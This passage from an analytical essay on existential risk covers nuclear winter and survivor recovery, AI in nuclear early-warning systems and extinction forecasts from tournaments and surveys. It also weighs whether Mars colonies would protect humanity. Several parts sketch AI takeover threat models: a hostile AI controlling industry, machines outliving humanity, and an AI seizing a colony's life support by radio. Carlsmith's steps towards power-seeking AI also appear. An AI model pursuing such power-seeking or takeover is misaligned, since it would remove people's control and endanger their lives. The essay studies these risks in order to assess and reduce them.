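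Fallout wouldn't change this conclusion. It is deadliest downwind of explosions near the ground, and it fades quickly. As a rule of thumb, its radiation falls to a tenth for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth as strong as after one hour. People in shelters could survive the most dangerous period, and large areas would receive very little fallout.

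Many of the survivors would probably be in the Southern Hemisphere, which has no nuclear-armed states and more ocean to keep temperatures steady. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on which places could best withstand global disasters, and Australia came up most often. It grows a lot of food, and in Xia and colleagues' simulations its wheat harvest shrank little or grew. But Australia might be a target because it is an American ally. New Zealand, Argentina and Uruguay also have many advantages. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands produce more food than they need and could maintain traditional ways of life without outside supplies.

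A mild climate wouldn't be enough to feed New Zealand in a severe nuclear winter. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* estimates that the frost-resistant crops the country grows now would supply only 29 per cent of its people's energy needs. Growing enough wheat and carrots for a basic diet would take 38 per cent of its cropland, so it has enough land. But its farmers would also need seed, fuel and a government able to organise the change before stored food ran out.

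Jehn and colleagues warn that islands could soon run short of any fuel and medicine they don't make themselves. Refugees might arrive in large numbers, and frost could burst water pipes across much of the Northern Hemisphere. A country with enough food could still have a famine if order broke down. Farmers who use little fertiliser or machinery would lose less when trade stopped, but those in the north would still face the cold.

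### Whether the survivors would recover

The worst of these wars would resemble the disaster that kills 90 per cent of people, which Luisa Rodriguez thought very unlikely to cause extinction. Survivors could learn to feed themselves while leftover supplies lasted. They would have to go without normal farming for a decade at most, and some regions would suffer far less than others.

A war fought with both nuclear and biological weapons might leave only 800,000 people alive. Rodriguez expects that further shocks would cut their number to tens of thousands over the following decades, but probably not to zero.

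This optimism depends on how many separate groups the survivors form. If 8 million people survive and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,000 with 800 groups of 10,000, 45 per cent with 80 groups, and 92 per cent with eight groups of a million. Rodriguez reasonably replies that a group of a million would be much less likely to die out than a group of 10,000.

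A common cause of death is a more serious problem. If c is the chance that a single cause kills every group, and 800 groups otherwise live or die independently, the chance of extinction is

c + (1 − c) × 0.99⁸⁰⁰

If c is 5 per cent, the result is 5.03 per cent. Almost all the danger comes from the common cause, and adding more groups does not reduce it. A nuclear winter would affect every group at once, though not equally. Rodriguez also worries that groups might avoid one another for fear of infection, until each became too small to survive.

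Rodriguez deliberately left out the possibility of a second catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction directly but would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. The fall in population alone would make humanity modestly more vulnerable. To leave only 8,000 people, a plague would have to kill all but one in a million of today's population, or all but one in 125,000 of a billion survivors. Losing laboratories, vaccine factories and working governments seems more dangerous. A second disaster could also strike the few regions where most of the survivors had gathered.

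People might also survive but never rebuild industry. Earlier generations have already used much of the most easily reached coal, oil and ore, so a second industrial revolution might be harder than the first. But the survivors would have advantages that the first industrialists lacked, including books, working examples of machines and cities full of refined metal. They would also have a very long time to try. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate, based on how long humans and their ancestors have lasted, that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any year. At that rate, humanity would have at least an even chance of lasting another 600,000 years.

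A permanent failure to rebuild would be an existential catastrophe, but it seems unlikely if the war left a billion people alive and several countries still working. It is more plausible if later disasters kept interrupting the recovery. No historical collapse has been large enough to test either prediction.

### AI in warning and command

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

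AI might have helped Petrov by comparing the satellite's report with other sensors. It could also spot false alarms sooner and give leaders more time to think. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI could shorten the time people have to respond and make complicated systems harder to understand. The federation, a think tank, also lists automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's advice too much, among the risks of AI.

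Automation bias could cancel out the benefit of a better warning system. Suppose a system gives one false alarm every ten years and officers would act on one in 100 of them. A false alarm would then start a war once every 1,000 years on average. If AI cut false alarms to one a century, but officers trusted it enough to act on half of them, a false alarm would start a war once every 200 years on average.

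AI could also change what countries expect from a war. Nuclear states deter attack partly by hiding missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. If AI could find these weapons, a country might be tempted to destroy them in a surprise attack. A rival that feared such an attack might launch at the first sign of danger, even if the AI worked less well than the rival believed. AI that can search satellite images for weapons could also help inspectors check that countries are keeping to arms control treaties.

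To keep people in meaningful control, the Federation of American Scientists recommends independent reviews, records of what AI systems do, and tests with human operators before anyone uses AI in systems close to nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Following that agreement would stop an AI from launching missiles itself, but a president with ten minutes to decide and only an AI's summary to read would have little real control.

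### What would happen to the machines

A nuclear war in the near future would probably delay the spread of machines into space by decades or more. Most of the world's heavy industry, including its advanced chip factories, is in the Northern Hemisphere, and much of it is in countries that would be fighting or in their allies. None of the most likely refuges makes advanced chips.

Production could fall by much more than the share of factories destroyed, because factories depend on one another. Jehn and colleagues cite an estimate that destroying about 30 per cent of Japan's industrial capacity in the Second World War cut its production by about 80 per cent. Explosions high in the atmosphere could also damage electronics and power grids over a huge area, and soot would reduce the output of solar panels. Survivors short of food would have little reason to use their remaining fuel for data centres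 or rockets.

An AI that still depended on those factories would therefore have a reason to prevent a nuclear war. That reason would weaken once machines could make their own chips and power supplies away from Earth. Soot in the Earth's atmosphere wouldn't dim the sunlight on the Moon, and machines there wouldn't need food. A war at that stage could leave people struggling to rebuild on Earth while the machines kept multiplying.

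## How the cases compare and how likely they are thought to be

The disasters that could end human civilisation differ in how many people they could reach and whether they would leave any machines running.

| Cause | Could it reach every human? | Must anyone intend it? | Who could cause it? | How fast? | Would it leave machines able to expand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile or indifferent AI | Yes, once it controls industry | No | A few companies and states | Days to centuries | Yes, if it can run without people |
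| Gradual displacement | Perhaps, by taking land or overheating the planet | No | Most companies and governments together | Decades to centuries | Yes |
| Falling births | Only if no community keeps having children | No | Nearly everyone together | About 1,000 years | Only if people have built machines that maintain themselves |
| Deliberate handover | Yes, if people keep nothing back | Yes | A few developers, or a small group | Years to generations | Yes |
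| Weapons anyone could make | Only if they spread by themselves | Usually | Possibly thousands of people | Days to years | Not today |
| Ordinary engineered disease | Very unlikely | No, it could escape | States and skilled laboratories | Months to years | Not today |
| Mirror bacteria | Possibly | No, they could escape | Nobody yet | Probably years | Not today |
| Nuclear war | Very unlikely | No, a false alarm could start it | Nine states | Hours, then years of famine | Not for decades |

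Disease and nuclear war threaten machine industry as well as people, because a nuclear war would destroy factories and power grids and a plague would leave nobody to run them. In an AI takeover or a gradual displacement, machines already run much of the economy by the time people lose control of it, so they would remain as humanity's successor. The entries marked "not today" would change once machines could maintain themselves.

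The causes that many people could set off tend to leave survivors. An AI able to hunt down the last humans would probably come from one of a handful of developers, so governments would have fewer places to watch. Mirror bacteria could become an exception to this pattern if many laboratories became able to make them. Punishment would do little to prevent most of these dangers, because they could occur without anyone wanting the result.

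### What long survival rules out

The firmest estimate concerns natural disasters. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how high the yearly risk could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the risk in any one year is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt)

If the yearly risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the true natural risk is almost certainly lower. If the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, a one-in-ten chance of survival corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 per century.

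Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether our long record of survival might just reflect luck, using models in which humans must become capable of science before they die out. If species like ours usually lasted 1,000 years but usually needed a million years to develop science, the few that succeeded would typically have done so within about 1,000 years, and so would have a short record. Our 200,000-year record is therefore still good evidence of a low risk. In the simplest model, allowing for luck weakens the strictest bound by a factor of only about 1.2.

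The argument would fail if science always took almost exactly 200,000 years to develop. But some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, which suggests that the timing wasn't fixed.

The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural risk consistent with the record. *Extinction of the human species* also reports Seth Baum's warning that natural hazards may be more dangerous now because modern civilisation is fragile in ways earlier societies weren't.

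### The 2022 tournament

Dangers that people create have no comparable record, so researchers collect opinions about them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people who had predicted short-term events unusually well. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others.

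The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to see who was right, so on the distant questions it rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, which is slightly too broad, since humanity might recover from a few thousand people. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median answers for each cause. Dividing their extinction figure by their catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how often they expected a catastrophe to lead to extinction.

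| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered disease | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural disease | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The last column matches the comparison of mechanisms fairly well. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The shares are approximate because a ratio of two medians needn't match any one person's view. The disease figures come from a single survey after the tournament, because funders worried that discussing engineered germs might spread dangerous ideas.

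The median forecasts for extinction from each separate cause add up to 0.47 per cent, less than half the median forecast for extinction from any cause. Medians don't have to add up to the median for the total, and some forecasters may have allowed for unlisted causes.

Experts gave much higher numbers than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert saw a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. The AI specialists put extinction from AI at 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. A commenter on the announcement notes that experts put extinction from nuclear war at 0.55 per cent, and considers even the superforecasters' 0.074 per cent too high. That criticism seems fair, since nobody has described a plausible way for nuclear weapons to kill everyone.

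Four months of argument changed few minds. Some participants blamed the format, in which people exchanged hastily written notes with mostly anonymous teammates and could wait more than a week for a reply.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers also gave lower estimates of risk. Among the best fifth, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088 per cent and AI specialists put it at 0.24 per cent. But these groups contained only 16 superforecasters and five AI specialists, and predicting other people's answers well doesn't show that someone is right about AI.

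By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

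The superforecasters' estimate depended on when they expected advanced AI to arrive. In a follow-up survey, those who replied put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent, but at 1 per cent if AI that could fully replace human labour, or change the world as much, arrived by 2070. The same assumption raised the AI specialists' figure from 2 to 6 per cent. A superforecaster who now expects such AI much sooner than they did in 2022 therefore has a reason to raise their estimate.

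Over all 38 questions, experts answering within their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was almost unrelated to how large they thought the long-term risks were, so the check doesn't show which group to believe. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

### Surveys and newer forecasts

Surveys of AI researchers reach more people but give them less time to think. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One version of its main question asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave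 very large numbers.

The question combines extinction with replacement, so the answers aren't directly comparable with the tournament's. A researcher who expects people to live comfortably under permanent machine rule could answer 50 per cent while thinking extinction very unlikely.

More recent forecasts haven't converged:

- *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of the prediction site Metaculus gave a mean of 5 per cent for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.
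- Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, points out that Evan Hubinger's estimate for extinction from AI within a decade, more than 10 per cent, is over three times what the tournament's AI specialists gave for the rest of the century.
- Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly in the very near term, according to Semafor. This is a forecast of takeover and has no number attached.
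- For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models' answer of about 10 per cent is weak evidence, because they learned from human writing that includes many of the estimates above.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates ranging from under 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Sources can also report different estimates for the same person. The same list gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 per cent, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives it as 50 per cent.

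In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that humanity had a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century. He put the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30 and from nuclear war at one in 1,000. These figures still circulate, but they are now mainly of historical interest, because Ord wanted only to convey the right order of magnitude and wrote before most of the recent progress in AI. People also misquote them. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* presents the one in six as the probability of human extinction, although Ord's figure also includes futures in which people survive with their prospects ruined.

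### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet published a three-year study of threats to health this century. Dockrill reports that the commission saw "extinction potential" before 2100 in only two of its 17 threats, and thought both improbable. One was malicious AI, including its use to make biological weapons, and the other was nuclear conflict followed by famine. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it considered them too unlikely.

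The commission adds less new evidence than its prominence suggests, because its odds of extinction from AI, 0.4 per cent from superforecasters and 3 per cent from specialists, come from the 2022 tournament, as Anderson explains. Treating the commission and the tournament as separate findings would count the same opinions twice. The tournament also asked about extinction from AI in general, including cases where nobody had used the AI maliciously.

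The commission also left out mirror life as too early to quantify, which doesn't mean the commission thought it was safe. It is hard to rank something by measured or forecast harm when it doesn't exist yet.

The commission measured the other 15 threats in years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. Each could take at least a billion such years by 2100. Obesity is the largest, and better policy could save 23.1 billion of the years it would take. A rough equivalent for extinction is 328 billion years, if 8.2 billion people each lost 40 good years. At the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent chance of extinction from AI, the expected loss is 1.3 billion years, and at the specialists' 3 per cent it is 9.8 billion. Extinction from AI would therefore belong on the list even at the lower figure, but it would rank below obesity at either figure unless people who haven't been born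 yet also count.

### Why the numbers are so far apart

Nobody has watched a species like ours go extinct, and forecasts of extinction can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain hundreds of times can check whether it rained on about 30 per cent of those days. Humanity's survival to 2100 would do little to show whose estimate was better, because people who gave extinction by then a 0.4 per cent chance and people who gave it 10 per cent all thought survival was more likely.

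In a tournament-related survey of the public, estimates of the probability of extinction were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. People who see percentages may feel that 1 per cent is the lowest sensible answer. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect surprised its researchers, but expected it to be smaller among experts and superforecasters, who think about probabilities more often. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter when the estimates are this low.

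The AI researchers' answers also varied with the wording of the question. *Extinction of the human species* reports that the share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent.

The answers also depend on who is asked. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard University, the average answer to nearly the same question was 50.5 per cent beforehand, three times the researchers' mean. People who go to such an event are probably more worried than most. The tournament had the same problem to a lesser degree. About 42 per cent of its experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. And 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusually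 committed to the subject.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from people's general sense of how fragile the world is, rather than from their knowledge of AI or disease.

The causes also depend on one another, which a list of separate percentages can't show. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe this century, and that a plague has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in a healthy world. If a nuclear war left the survivors so weak that the plague's chance of killing them all rose to 1 in 100, the combination would add

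0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 0.04 per cent,

which is four times the risk from the plague alone. It isn't obvious whether to count this as a death from war or from disease. An AI that used a virus to kill everyone presents the same difficulty, since one forecaster might count it under AI and another under engineered disease.

Dependence between risks can also make their total too high. If the same failure of government would lead to both an engineered plague and an AI takeover, adding the two risks counts some futures twice.

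### Inflated or too low

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. *Extinction of the human species* cites this criticism, along with an earlier study that concluded an engineered germ was extremely unlikely to cause extinction. Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters' figure. Part of the gap comes from Ord's broader definition, but that can't easily explain all of it, because a disease that killed all but a few million people would probably not ruin humanity's prospects forever. On engineered disease, Thorstad's position is more convincing, unless mirror bacteria prove as dangerous as some biologists fear.

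The surveys of AI researchers also have critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that effective altruists' interest in speculative disasters draws attention from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This objection is about priorities and doesn't show that extinction is unlikely. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and says misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey.

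Others think the usual figures are much too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom from AI above 95 per cent. Anyone who expects an AI to care even slightly about people has little reason to accept that number.

A calculation by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith shows where such disagreements enter. Carlsmith estimated four steps towards disaster by 2070:

1. People can build AI systems advanced enough to be dangerous, at an affordable cost (65 per cent).
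2. They have strong incentives to build and use them (80 per cent).
3. Making systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than making ones that do but look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of these systems do seek power and cause enormous damage, perhaps over a trillion dollars' worth (65 per cent).

Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives about 14 per cent, and Carlsmith's estimate for a disaster on the scale of extinction was 5 per cent. By late 2026 the first step looks close to certain. Replacing its 65 per cent with 100 per cent, and keeping the rest unchanged, raises the first figure from 14 to 21 per cent and the second from 5 to nearly 8 per cent. The third step is now probably the most uncertain, and progress in AI's abilities doesn't by itself show how hard AI is to control.

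People who give low estimates can still take the risk seriously. When the tournament's organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing existential disasters, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

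### Whether settling space would protect people

A second home would help if disasters on the Earth left it untouched. Suppose that in some century the Earth has a 1 per cent chance of losing everyone, and that a colony on Mars has a 20 per cent chance of dying out for reasons of its own. If the two are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.2 per cent. But if half of the Earth's 1 per cent comes from something that would also kill the colony, the chance of losing both is

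0.5% + (0.5% × 20%) = 0.6%.

The colony then removes two fifths of the risk instead of four fifths, and no improvement to its farms or pumps can bring the remaining risk below 0.5 per cent.

Distance would protect a Mars colony well against disease from Earth. The journey takes more than six months with present rockets, so most infections would cause symptoms before the ship arrived, and the colony could refuse to let it land. A germ with a very long incubation period might still get through, as might mirror bacteria hidden in cargo. A nuclear war on Earth would not reach Mars unless the two sides had weapons there.

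A hostile AI would be much harder to escape. Software can travel to Mars by radio in 3 to 22 minutes, and computers would control the colony's air, water and heat. The colonists would also have no wilderness to hide in. By the superforecasters' estimates, AI accounts for about four fifths of the listed risk of extinction, so a colony that protected people perfectly from everything else would remove only about a fifth of that risk.

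To outlast the Earth, a Mars colony would have to survive without imports, and that would take much of the technology that self-copying machines need. By the time people could live there unaided, machines might be able to do so too. In that case, the colony would not be ready as a refuge until self-copying machines, the danger it protects against least, already existed.

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion into space would make human extinction more likely. Colonies could become rivals of the Earth and of one another, and their distance would make them hard for any government to control. Their inhabitants might change so much, through engineering or evolution, that they no longer saw people on Earth as their own kind. Spacecraft that can deflect asteroids could also be used to aim them at the Earth.

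The asteroid argument depends on how small the natural danger is. *Extinction of the human species* gives the chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth in the coming century as about 1 in 120,000. The ability to move large asteroids would do more harm than good if the chance of somebody using it to aim one at the Earth were greater than that. But steering an asteroid into the Earth is usually much harder than making one that is already on course to hit miss, so people could develop a modest ability to deflect asteroids without gaining a practical weapon.

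Deudney's point about rivalry is harder to answer. A colony that could survive the loss of the Earth would also be free to defy governments on Earth, and might have less to lose from a war. A small research base would pose little danger of this kind, but it also wouldn't protect humanity much. Sealed shelters underground or on remote islands would cost far less than a colony and would protect people from many of the same disasters. A colony would have its clearest advantage if the whole planet became uninhabitable, because shelters wouldn't help then.
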